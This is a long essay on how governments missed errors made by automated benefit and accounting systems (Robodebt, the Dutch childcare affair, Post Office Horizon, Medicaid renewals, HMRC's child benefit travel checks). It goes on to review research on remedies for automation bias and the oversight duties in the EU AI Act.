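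### Dutch warnings

As early as August 2013, officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs pointed out that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who had not known the rules. In 2017, the National Ombudsman reported on several hundred families whose allowance the tax authority had stopped. The government treated this as an isolated case it had already resolved. Two reports in March 2020 showed that the problems were more widespread and that the legislation itself was too rigid.

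The committee cited both ignorance and avoidance. It found that ministries shared information poorly, both internally and with each other, and that no leading politician or official recognised how serious the problems were or took responsibility for them. It also listed reasons people gave for delay, including fear of legal and financial consequences and bad publicity. Renske Leijten, a member of the committee, went further in DutchNews' *Renske Leijten* (2020), arguing that officials had deliberately ignored the warning signs. The committee's wording leaves more room for the possibility that some people saw individual complaints without recognising the wider problem.

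A second parliamentary inquiry looked at Dutch fraud policy more widely. It found that digitisation and spending cuts had left people with less help filling in forms, while stricter fraud laws led agencies to punish innocent mistakes more harshly (NL Times, *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”*, 2024). *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare* (Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe, 2025) describes similar pressures at two other Dutch benefit agencies, which must consider each person's circumstances but also standardise their work to save money. Many of the parents were still waiting for effective compensation in 2024, and one couple was still trying to get their children back from foster care (DutchNews, *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress*, 2024).

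### A system that was mostly wrong

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS that could accuse claimants of fraud automatically. Most of these automated findings were reportedly wrong. The system ran that long even though the argument that reliable machines make people careless implies that somebody would quickly notice a machine that is usually wrong.

A small audit would have revealed the agency's problem. If half of the findings were wrong, a random check of ten would have a 99.9 percent chance of catching at least one mistake. So a machine's errors can continue without anyone acting on them even when the machine isn't highly reliable. This does not refute the research on complacency, which concerns people who are supposed to be checking the machine. The error rate alone also can't be used to tell whether the agency's managers knew about the errors or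 had never checked even a small sample.

### Failing to notice and declining to act

The evidence of what managers knew is much better for Robodebt, and it points mainly to institutional causes. The government expected to save 1.7 billion dollars over five years from a package of measures, with most of the savings coming from this scheme. Senior staff measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. The 4,550 dollars demanded from the waitress therefore counted as a gain, and an officer who cancelled the debt would have reduced the savings. Even a fully alert officer could have had a reason to leave the debt in place.

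The errors were harder to see because people had to disprove the debts themselves. In the department's records, someone who never received the letter looked the same as someone who had no answer to it. Anyone who paid a false debt because they couldn't find their payslips would have looked like someone who owed the money.

Something like complacency may still have affected people further from the files. A tax office witness told the commission that the office had taken no specific steps to check that every use of its data was lawful under social security law. Karen Harfield, a senior manager, had told a superior that averaging was only a last resort. The New Daily's *Robodebt inquiry probes department role* (2022) reports that she agreed this was incorrect and said others had described it to her that way. She also testified that by about September 2016 she did know that averaging affected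 more people than originally intended, according to The New Daily's *Top staff ‘resistant’ to Robodebt overhaul* (2022).

Harm is unnoticed if nobody who could stop it has the information to recognise it. To show that people ignored it, an inquiry has to establish that somebody with the power to act received that information and understood it. The waitress may not know that her debt is false, while a department lawyer knows that the method is unsound. Cabinet members may have known neither, because the proposal didn't mention averaging. Morrison told the commission that departmental staff were to blame for this omission, although he had signed the earlier briefing that raised the need for legislation. The scheme was part of one of 51 budget proposals from his portfolio. That number might explain how a minister could overlook a legal doubt, but it can't explain why averaging continued after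 the press coverage of January 2017, the tribunal's rulings and the draft opinion of August 2018.

Some officials also seem to have avoided finding out more. The government hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help repair the scheme but never took receipt of its critical report, so officials could truthfully say they hadn't read it. The public service commissioner's phrase "knew, or ought to have known" covers this avoidance as well as ordinary ignorance and deliberate disregard. That may be enough to discipline somebody, but preventing a repetition requires knowing which of the three occurred. Better error statistics might have helped a manager who believed that averaging was a last resort, but they would have made little difference to one who had already read the legal advice, unless somebody else could see the figures and stop the scheme.

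The record of warnings about Robodebt is unusually strong. The commission received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, and the warnings came independently from lawyers, staff, welfare organisations and the tribunal. Hindsight still makes warnings look clearer than they were, because an inquiry searches for the few emails that turned out to be right.

A more serious limitation is that governments rarely hold inquiries into harm that nobody has noticed. Robodebt and the Dutch affair became public because the people harmed, and others on their behalf, complained for years. Those complaints also left a record of letters and rulings. Inquiries therefore probably make deliberate disregard look more common, compared with ignorance, than it is.

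## Inquiries into rare faults in systems that mostly worked

Robodebt's averaging rule misjudged almost everyone whose income varied, so a lawyer could have found the fault in nearly any file. Other systems give most people the right result and harm a minority, which lets their managers truthfully quote a reassuring figure. Judgments, official letters and audits document three such cases: the accounting software in British post offices, the renewal of public health cover in the United States, and a British check on child benefit.

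### Horizon and the single branch

The Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Subpostmasters, who run most of its branches under contract, entered their sales and payments, and Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If it showed 30,000 pounds and the subpostmaster counted 28,000, the branch had a shortfall of 2,000 pounds. Theft, a miscount, a mistyped payment or a software fault could explain the difference. The Post Office generally expected subpostmasters to make up the money, and it prosecuted many of them. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* (Press Association, October 2026) reports that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted. Some went to prison, and some took their own lives.

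Thousands of branches used Horizon every day, and most of them had no serious dispute with the Post Office. Prosecutors used this record against individuals. At Seema Misra's trial in Guildford in 2010, the prosecution presented Horizon as a robust system in use across the country. The jury convicted Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing more than 74,000 pounds. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

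The system's overall record is weak evidence about any one branch unless faults are equally likely at all branches. Suppose a fault occurs only when a counter loses its connection halfway through a payment. Most branches would never have this fault, but one with a bad telephone line might have it every month. The subpostmaster there would be right about the errors in her accounts even though the system worked at the other branches, as the Post Office said.

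She would also have found it hard to prove. English courts presumed that a computer had been working properly unless someone produced evidence otherwise. Fujitsu's engineers kept logs of known errors, but subpostmasters couldn't see them, and the reports available in branches often didn't show how a discrepancy had arisen.

In 2013 Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants hired by the Post Office, reported that it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems, but that two software defects had affected 76 branches. The Post Office stressed the first finding. The 76 branches were well under 1 percent of the more than 11,000 in the network, but a fault that is far from system-wide can still ruin dozens of people. The more useful figure would have been the share of disputed shortfalls that a software fault had caused. To estimate it, the Post Office would have had to sample those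 disputes and search Fujitsu's records for each one.

### The calculation in the 2019 trial

More than 500 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates, took the Post Office to court. One question in the Horizon Issues trial of 2019 was whether Horizon was "robust" and extremely unlikely to be the cause of shortfalls in branches. In outline, the Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, estimated the number of branch accounts that software faults had falsified and compared it with the roughly three million monthly accounts that all branches had produced since the system began. He then worked out how many of the faults should have fallen on the claimants' branches, given how much business they did. The number was so small that he concluded faults could explain only a tiny part of the claimants' losses.

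An estimate of how many false accounts the claimants had can be far too low if it treats their branches as typical. Suppose, using invented figures, that faults falsified 3,000 of the three million accounts, and that the claimants' branches produced 2 percent of all accounts. If faults were no more common in those branches than elsewhere, 60 of the false accounts would be theirs. But people join such a lawsuit because they have had shortfalls they can't explain, so treating their branches as typical is close to assuming that their complaints are unfounded. If half of the false accounts were theirs, they would have had 1,500, or 25 times as many.

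The total of 3,000 would be doubtful too. An expert can count the faults that engineers noticed and recorded, but has to guess at the rest, including any that the Post Office blamed on a subpostmaster's carelessness. In the trial transcript, Opus 2's *Horizons Issues* (2019), Worden corrects what he had said two days earlier about another input, the figure 1.7, which was the average number of products a customer buys at a time. That slip may not have mattered much, but when an expert multiplies several estimates together, an error in any of them affects the result.

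In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser of the High Court rejected the exercise because he considered its assumptions insupportable. He relied instead on evidence of particular faults and their effects on branch accounts. He found that the original Horizon was far from robust, that the version introduced in 2010 was somewhat better, and that faults in both had caused shortfalls on many occasions. He accepted that the version in use by the trial was much more robust. This later improvement is a reason to trust a branch account from 2019, but it can't support a conviction from 2005.

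Worden's approach would have been reasonable for a manager deciding whether to replace Horizon, who needs to know how often it goes wrong across all branches. But a court deciding whether one subpostmaster owes 2,000 pounds already knows that something unusual happened in her branch, and has to compare the possible causes. If theft and serious miscounting are also rare, a rare software fault may be the most likely cause.

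Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry into Horizon, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's summary, *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), reports that he called the impact on people "disastrous". Some were held liable for small sums and others were wrongly imprisoned. In the full volume, he concludes that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, while the organisation continued to say that its data was accurate.

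The inquiry has not yet published its account of who knew what, and when. Williams (2026) wrote in July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, that five more volumes would be published together and that he was still some months from finishing them. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that more than 14,000 people had received about 1.7 billion pounds in compensation by 30 September 2026.

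### Medicaid renewals by household

Medicaid is government health insurance for Americans on low incomes, and the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP) covers children whose families earn somewhat more. Each state runs its renewals under federal rules. During the pandemic, states had to keep people enrolled, but in spring 2023 they began to review everybody's eligibility again.

A renewal starts with a computer program that looks for reliable information the state already holds, such as income data. If this shows that somebody still qualifies, the state must renew their cover without asking them for anything. Otherwise, the state sends a form, and people who don't return it lose their cover.

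Some states ran the first step for whole households instead of for each person. *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023), a letter to the states from the responsible federal agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, explains the consequences. Children qualify at much higher incomes than adults. In most states the limit for adults is at or below 133 percent of the federal poverty level, while the median limit for children is 255 percent.

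A mother and son in a state with those two limits might have a household income of 180 percent of the poverty level. If the state has reliable data on that income, it should renew the son's coverage at once and send a form about the mother, who may no longer qualify. The faulty program can't renew the household as a whole, so it renews nobody. If the form goes to an old address and no reply comes, both lose their coverage.

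A reviewer who opened the son's file would see an accurate record that the state had sent a form and the deadline had passed without an answer. To find the mistake, she would have to ask why the state had needed a form for him at all.

States recorded such losses as "procedural", meaning that somebody had not completed the paperwork. Disability Scoop's *Feds Warn Medicaid Programs Against Wrongly Dropping Beneficiaries* cites figures from KFF, a health policy research organisation, showing that states had removed more than 5.5 million people by late August 2023, 74 percent of them for procedural reasons. This very high share didn't point to a programming error, since people may ignore a form because they have moved or found other insurance. The label also implied that the family had caused the loss. A count of people the state had removed but could have renewed from its own data would have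 exposed the fault directly.

CMS was already working with individual states on other renewal problems when it learned of this one. It does not explain in the letter what first drew its attention to the problem. NAMD, the association of state Medicaid directors, said on the day of the letter, 30 August, that CMS had identified the issue about two weeks earlier and that it had "not emerged previously". The federal rule was much older, so some programs may have contained the fault for years. Nobody would have lost cover because of it while states had to keep everybody enrolled.

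The letter made every state test its own program and report back by 13 September. Twenty-nine states and the District of Columbia reported the fault, according to CBS News, and nearly 500,000 people were to regain coverage. CMS had no count of the children among them and said only that it was "a significant number". *Medicaid coverage to be reinstated for 500,000 people improperly disenrolled* (Becker's) reports that Nevada and Pennsylvania each estimated more than 100,000 people affected, so the two states probably accounted for over 40 percent of the total. Maryland reinstated 5,153 people under 19, according to *Federal officials warn of inappropriate Medicaid terminations* (Maryland Matters, 2023).

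The total depended on the states' own tests and estimates, so it may be too low if a state tested badly. It could also be too high, because CMS told states to restore coverage for a whole household if they couldn't quickly identify which members were affected, and that would have included some parents who no longer qualified. The instruction also shows that some states could tell little from their own records about whom they had harmed.

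By 22 September, states had removed at least 7.2 million people from Medicaid, including at least 1.4 million children, according to HealthDay's *Medicaid reinstated for nearly 500,000 children and families* (2023). The nearly 500,000 people due to regain cover were about 7 percent of those removed. Checking children in households with an adult on Medicaid would have revealed the fault much sooner than checking random files.

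States had to restore coverage from the date it ended and tell people how to get unpaid medical bills covered. This helps a family that went to the doctor and received a bill more than one that stayed at home because it thought it had no insurance.

### Travel records and child benefit

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but after the initial claim HMRC may not hear from a family until the child turns 16, so it can keep paying for years after the family emigrates. To find such cases, it asked the Home office, the interior ministry, to match claimants against airline passenger data and identify those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

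The data recorded an intention to travel, so a family that booked a flight and cancelled at the last moment could appear to have left and never come back. A family that flew out and returned by ferry could also appear to have stayed abroad, because the first matches used only flights. The UK does not currently collect border control data on people leaving. HMRC knew about these weaknesses and accepted that a match could only be the start of an enquiry.

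In the 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore first looked up each claimant in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) records, which show wages and the tax deducted from them. If a claimant had kept working in the UK, HMRC opened no enquiry. It suspended everyone else's benefit at once and wrote to ask them for proof that they lived there. The pilot seemed to work well. HMRC found 61 percent of the suspended claimants ineligible, compared with 50 percent in its other child benefit checks, and estimated that it had prevented about £15 million in wrong payments.

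The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, describes three changes that HMRC made before it used the method nationally in August 2025:

- It moved the PAYE check from the beginning of the process to the end. The experienced staff were not yet available, and HMRC considered the check too difficult for the temporary staff who replaced them.
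- It sent people who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The pilot's form had 14.
- The Home Office searched the last five years of travel instead of the last 12 months. Nobody at HMRC had planned this, and HMRC noticed only after it had begun.

Staff decided on the first two changes at a workshop in May 2025. No single senior official was responsible for the project, and nobody formally assessed the risks. The government board gave the data sharing its final approval in July without hearing about the changes. In a written answer that November (UK Parliament, 2025), a minister said that HMRC had left out the PAYE check to "streamline the process". The shortage of trained staff that HMRC described to the auditors is a more informative explanation, because it shows that HMRC had lost the people who could do the check.

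HMRC told the auditors that it didn't use automated decision-making and that a member of staff suspended each payment. But without the PAYE records, that person had little to compare the travel match with, so the human check was still part of the process but lacked the information that had made it useful.

The following table uses National Audit Office figures as of April 2026. It covers the claimants whose payments HMRC suspended, so it excludes the 527 whom the PAYE check had cleared beforehand in the pilot.

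| | Pilot, 2024 | First national use, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Later confirmed eligible or cleared by PAYE records | 1,411 (39%) | 14,156 (59%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (61%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

With the 527 included, 46 percent of matched claimants in the pilot turned out to be eligible or were cleared, still well below the 59 percent in 2025.

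### Two error rates for the same suspensions

Before the national launch, HMRC correctly estimated that the eligible claimants affected by the scheme would make up less than 1 percent of all recipients. The 14,156 eligible or cleared claimants were about 0.2 percent of 6.9 million, so by this measure the scheme left 99.8 percent of families unharmed.

The estimate that fewer than 1 percent of recipients were wrongly suspended would have held even if every suspension had been a mistake, because HMRC suspended only about 0.3 percent of recipients. The figure mostly reflects how few families HMRC investigated. Adding another million families whom it never investigated would lower the rate without reducing the number wrongly suspended.

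The second rate is the same 14,156 claimants divided by the 23,794 whom HMRC suspended, which gives 59 percent, almost 300 times the first rate. Both rates are accurate. A parent can use the first to judge whether the scheme is likely to affect her, but an official deciding whether to stop a payment because of a travel match needs the second, since he acts only on matches. If most matches are people entitled to the money, he should ask the claimant before stopping the payment.

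The pilot had already produced a version of this second rate. HMRC reported that 61 percent of suspended claimants were ineligible and saw this as confirming its decision to suspend payments immediately. The other 39 percent had therefore lost their benefit by mistake, at least temporarily. HMRC expected those families to face only a small administrative burden. For a family with two children, the benefit is worth about 45 pounds a week at 2026 rates, so a six-week suspension would withhold about 270 pounds, even if HMRC repaid it later.

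Dropping the PAYE check explains roughly half of the rise from 39 to 59 percent. When HMRC brought back a simplified version that autumn, it cleared 5,327 claimants. If it had cleared the same people at the start, HMRC would have suspended 18,467 claimants, of whom 8,829, or 48 percent, were eligible. This estimate is rough because the simplified check was less strict than the one in the pilot. HMRC's own explanation for the difference between the two stages is that it began accepting confirmation by telephone, without documents, during the autumn. The longer search period may also have contributed, since it could catch a family that had been abroad before the child was born.

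The eligibility decisions are also imperfect evidence of who was eligible. Telephone confirmation probably let through some people who had moved abroad, so 59 percent may be somewhat too high. It could also be too low, because HMRC ended the payments of people who didn't reply. A family that never received the letter could therefore count as ineligible, much as a failure to reply had counted as a debt under Robodebt. The pilot's 61 percent has the same weakness.

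Even the headline number depends on whom one counts. The National Audit Office reported in its press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* that over 8,000 genuine claimants were suspended without warning. This seems to leave out the 5,327 cleared through PAYE records, whose payments HMRC had also stopped. *'Deeply troubling'*, an earlier article by the Northern Irish news site The Detail, put the share of genuine claimants at 63 percent, but thousands of cases were still open then.

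### Flights from Belfast

People in Northern Ireland can easily fly from Belfast, return through Dublin and drive home across an open border. The Home Office data would show them leaving the UK and not coming back. About 800 of the suspended claimants lived in Northern Ireland.

Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, suggested that the pilot had been too small to reveal this. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17,000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) quotes him as saying that it had probably included only about 140 Northern Irish cases. This partly explains why the problem was missed, because those cases were only about 3 percent of the pilot's matches and mistakes among them would barely have changed the total. But a few dozen travellers through Dublin would have been enough for somebody reading their explanations together to recognise a pattern. There may have been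 fewer than that, however, and HMRC later found that Northern Irish claimants who travelled to other destinations were about as likely to be ineligible as claimants elsewhere in the UK.

The gap in the data was already documented, so no sample was really needed. Someone who knew how people in Belfast travel could have predicted the problem from a description of the matching rule.

### Who noticed, and how soon

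A court established Horizon's faults about 20 years after the system was introduced, though subpostmasters had complained long before. CMS found the Medicaid error about four and a half months after states resumed removing people. HMRC recognised that it had a problem in mid-October 2025, two and a half months after the national launch and one month after it began to open enquiries in large numbers. The pilot had given HMRC evidence of many wrongful suspensions about a year before it treated them as a problem.

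What the harmed people could know partly explains the difference. A mother in Belfast whose benefit stops because she has supposedly emigrated knows at once that this is false, though HMRC sees no sign of an error. A subpostmaster with a shortfall of 2,000 pounds can't rule out that she miscounted or that an assistant stole the money. Parents who lost Medicaid might have blamed themselves for forgetting to return a form, without knowing that their son had never needed the form.

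Timing also mattered. HMRC opened 5,240 new enquiries in its busiest week, so thousands of families had the same experience within a month or two and could recognise it in each other's accounts. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry* describes how the site and the Guardian brought the suspensions to public attention. Horizon's faults, by contrast, appeared in different branches over many years. Subpostmasters have often recalled that helpline staff told them nobody else was having such trouble, which made a widespread problem look like a personal failing.

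HMRC could have seen its problem in the telephone figures. Calls from claimants rose from 4 percent of open enquiries in the week of 15 September to 13 percent two weeks later. The rise was ambiguous, because the rate had briefly reached 10 percent in August, when there were few enquiries, and HMRC had expected more calls as it expanded. Its complaint figures were less useful, because they covered all child benefit claims together and didn't rise. Among 6.9 million families, even a few hundred complaints would have been hard to notice. By April 2026 HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, fewer than one in 250 of those who turned out to be eligible or cleared. When the auditors asked about claimants' experience, HMRC cited the low numbers of complaints and compensation payments.

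The individual complaints also sounded unrelated, although the same matching rule had counted all the families as having left. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family who did not travel because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, and people who had booked business trips and then changed their plans. An official who handled one of these calls could reasonably have apologised for an unlucky coincidence and restored the payment.

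It probably also mattered who stood to lose if the fault was found. The Post Office claimed the missing money from subpostmasters, prosecuted them and vouched for the system, so admitting any fault threatened its earlier cases. CMS had no stake in the states' programs, could test all of them against one written rule, and could use federal money to put pressure on them. HMRC was in between. It had promised savings from the scheme, but it commissioned an internal audit soon after the problems emerged and changed the process within two to four weeks. In the second rollout, which began in March 2026, HMRC checks PAYE records first and gives claimants a month to reply before stopping any payment. People who can't be cleared from those records must still clear themselves. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* notes that this applies to people who are self-employed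 or living on benefits.

A fault may not be found until long after the system is retired. Some post offices used an earlier accounting program, Capture, between 1992 and 2000. In 2024, a report by the advisory firm Kroll found that it too was likely to have been faulty, and in October 2026 the government announced an investigation into other software from before Horizon.

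## Trials and rules meant to make missed errors visible

Each remedy for missed errors is based on an assumption about why people miss them. An office that plants known errors among its files assumes that caseworkers have stopped looking because errors are rare, while one that hides the software's proposal until caseworkers have reached their own decisions assumes that the proposal sways them. A trial in which a remedy helps people find more errors lends some support to the assumed cause, although the remedy may have worked for another reason. Most of the trials used pictures or short tasks, so they are better evidence about causes than about how much a benefits office would gain.

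### Planted errors

Airport security already tests officers with planted threats. A system called threat image projection inserts pictures of guns or bombs into the X-ray images of real passengers' bags and notifies officers immediately when they spot one. Many countries require it, partly because it identifies officers who miss too many of these images and need more training.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested whether such planted targets also help people find the real ones. In the first of four experiments, students searched 250 pictures for a letter T among Ls, and 25 of the pictures contained one. The researchers then scattered 50 extra pictures among the 250, all with a T, and showed the student where the T was after each one. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary pictures when the extra ones were included. In the third experiment, 32 students searched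 larger displays for either a T or an O while a camera tracked their eyes. They found 68.0 percent of the targets without the extra pictures and 75.6 percent with them, with no increase in false alarms.

The students' eye movements help explain the gain. With or without planted pictures, students looked at about 17 of the 24 letters before deciding that a picture held no target. But with planted pictures, they looked first at letters that resembled the target they had been seeing most often. As a result, the share of targets they missed because they never looked at them fell from 17.8 to 12.5 percent. They got no better at recognising a target once they had looked at it. The fourth experiment suggested that planted targets work by making targets seem more common, and that the feedback alone does not explain the benefit. These results support the view that rarity itself makes people miss things.

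In the second experiment, students got no better at finding one of two targets when every planted picture contained the other. Including a target in a fifth of the planted pictures was enough to produce a small benefit. A city that plants errors should therefore vary them.

Researchers disagree about whether planted targets make people better at telling targets from harmless items or just more willing to report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a summary of many experiments, describes how people became more willing to report targets after bursts of frequent targets with feedback. Such bursts had also raised false alarms in the experiments by Wolfe's group. The students searching for letters may have avoided false alarms because it is hard to see a T where there isn't one. A caseworker who expects more errors might telephone more employers unnecessarily.

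In the first experiment, planted pictures made up a sixth of what the students saw and raised the share of pictures with a target from 10 to 25 percent. A caseworker with 40 files a day and one real error a week would need a much smaller share of planted files to notice a change. One planted file a day would raise the error rate he sees from 0.5 to about 3 percent, for 2.5 percent more work, but the experiments don't show whether that is enough. The planted files must also look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) warn in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that some projected weapons look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective. Caseworkers might similarly learn to recognise fake payslips instead of wrong incomes.

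*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve the detection of targets compared with having two people screen each image. Planting may still be useful, since double screening may itself improve detection. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites one study in which a second searcher reduced the effect of rarity and another in which a second searcher didn't.

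### The caseworker's answer first

One remedy is to have people reach their own answer before they see the machine's. A caseworker who has already worked out 1,260 euros will probably notice if the software shows 1,460. This remedy assumes that people miss errors because the machine's answer influences them before they have formed their own. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that people became much worse at judging whether two faces matched when an AI gave them wrong advice. It describes the evidence for letting people judge first as preliminary.

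*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports another experiment, which compared advice that appeared at once with three arrangements that made people look at the faces first. In one, people could ask for the AI's answer. In another, they could ask for its similarity rating. In the third, they received advice only when the AI disagreed with them. None of the three significantly improved overall performance. People who asked for the AI's answer were more likely to follow it than people who saw it automatically, whether or not it was right. Presumably they asked because they were unsure, so they had little basis for rejecting the answer. When they didn't ask, they did better on pairs where the AI was wrong and worse on pairs where it was right, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

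Giving an independent answer may also make people reluctant to learn from the machine. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct ratings. But they changed only 21 percent of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17 percent after seeing a correct rating. The low rate after planted errors is reassuring, because experts should keep a good rating when the advice is bad. The low rate after correct ratings suggests that they may have made little use of good advice.

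The main drawback for the city is that the software saves very little time if caseworkers have to calculate every income themselves. The city could ask for a calculation in a random tenth of files, or four a day, which would also keep caseworkers in practice. But a caseworker who relies on the same outdated register will also arrive at 1,460 euros. Alberdi and colleagues also warned that judging first may not help where the software has made people stricter about everything it leaves unmarked.

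### Pauses and reasons

Slowing people down did not help in the experiments by Wolfe's group, though a compulsory pause should help if people miss errors because they are in a hurry. The probe-trial paper also reports that people did not search more thoroughly when an eye tracker showed them which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at, but that they found more targets overall when researchers filmed them. Being watched seems to increase effort, so some misses probably come from not trying hard enough, but people who were filmed still missed a larger share of rare targets than of common ones.

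A duty to give reasons relies on similar pressure. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for the public sector that draws on 35 systematic reviews, reports that holding people accountable for their decisions seems to counteract some automation bias. It also reports that officials may like a system less the more it forces them to pay attention. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people assign to language models, cites research in which forcing people to think made automation bias worse, and mentions doctors who grow tired of alerts.

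A duty like Avola's might discourage caseworkers from disagreeing with the software. To avoid this, a city could ask for reasons in a random sample of decisions, whether or not the caseworker followed the software. But a caseworker can always write "income above the limit", which is a good reason only if the income figure is correct.

### Confidence scores, warnings and training

Confidence scores are meant to show caseworkers which files to check, which might make their checking more effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that research on confidence scores and training has found inconsistent benefits. It describes a more promising version, conformal prediction, in which the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The machine decides alone if the set has one answer,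 and a person chooses if it has several. For certain tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they could choose only from the set.

The method sends people the cases where the machine's prediction is uncertain, so it can't help with errors made with high confidence. Suppose the city requires the set to contain the right answer in 99 percent of cases. If cleaners make up one applicant in a hundred, the software could meet this standard and still be wrong, with high confidence, about every cleaner. It would then refuse every eligible cleaner without showing a caseworker any of their files.

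Explanations can have a similar weakness. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When the machine gave a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation, the clinicians' accuracy fell significantly. A note on the cleaner's file that said "wage plus holiday money exceeds limit" would also sound convincing.

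Warnings have produced conflicting results. The 2024 guide by Zerilli and colleagues mentions simulated trials in which telling judges that a risk score was not very accurate may have reduced automation bias. But the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment followed discriminatory software as readily as fair software despite a warning. Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026) argue in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* that some remedies worsen over-reliance by suggesting that the AI suits the operator's task better than it does. A caseworker also cannot tell from a warning about accuracy which outputs to doubt.

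Training works better when people experience failures than when they only hear about them, but the experiments with alarms and coding suggest that the added caution may be narrow and short-lived. Still, warnings and training are cheap and easy to document, so they probably appeal to anyone who has to comply with a rule.

### Deciding closed cases again

A city could use all these remedies and still not know how many of its refusals are wrong. To find out, it can pick closed cases at random and have someone decide them again without seeing the software's output or the first decision. Because the reviewer has no proposal to defer to, the second decision can reveal errors that the first caseworker missed, whatever the cause.

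The closest available figures come from the simulation in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. 21 jurisdictions reached the target for payment errors when the AI found every error it could in principle detect and only flagged cases were reviewed. With a weaker AI, 25 reached it when ordinary reviews were done in addition to reviews of flagged cases. These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they illustrate why an office should also review cases that nothing has flagged.

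Appeals can't replace such a sample. They reveal a wrongful refusal only if the tenant suspects a mistake, appeals and wins. By Carney's estimate, very few of Robodebt's errors got that far. Appeals can also point to the wrong group. Suppose a city refuses 50,000 applications a year, including 1,500 from cleaners, and that 10 percent of the cleaners' refusals and 0.2 percent of the others are wrong.

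| | Cleaners | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 150 | 97 |
| Tenants who suspect a mistake | 20% | 40% |
| Share of those who appeal | 20% | 50% |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 50% | 60% |
| Successful appeals | 3 | about 12 |

The city makes 247 wrongful refusals but sees only 15 successful appeals. Four times as many of those appeals come from other applicants as from cleaners, although cleaners received most of the wrongful refusals. Teaching caseworkers to avoid the errors that come up on appeal would therefore direct their attention away from cleaners.

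An audit of outcomes can correct this. The city could re-decide 500 refusals of cleaners and 1,500 of other applicants. If it finds the expected 50 and 3 errors, scaling each count up to the size of its group gives estimates of 150 and 97 wrongful refusals. Pooling the two samples before scaling would be a mistake, because 53 errors in 2,000 files would give an estimate of more than 1,300 wrongful refusals citywide. The estimate for other applicants would still be rough, because three errors in 1,500 files are compatible with anything from about 20 to 280 wrongful refusals a year in that group.

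If each file takes an hour, the audit would need slightly more than one full-time employee. Auditors would need to contact tenants and should count those they can't reach as unknown. HMRC, by contrast, treated a lack of reply as a reason to end payments.

The EDPS objects that sampling comes too late for people already harmed by a wrong decision, and that people outside the sample may never learn of an error. It recommends sampling more heavily where risk is high or confidence is low, and using the results to correct the system. A correction next spring would at least let the cleaner repay her sister, but a second caseworker using the same register and manual would refuse her again.

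### The awareness rule in Article 14

The EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops the system) must enable these people "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act defines as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments in force since 27 July 2026 have delayed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

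In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that it addresses the causes of automation bias. A provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the organisation using the system (the "deployer" in the Act) controls the workload and the working environment. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think a plausible reading of Article 26 includes a duty to raise awareness of it. They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat Article 14 as a requirement to print a notice.

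Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives little reason to expect such a notice to help much, and a caseworker who knows about the bias may still have only four minutes per file. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because the Act requires effective oversight, it should be read as requiring measures that actually make the bias less likely.

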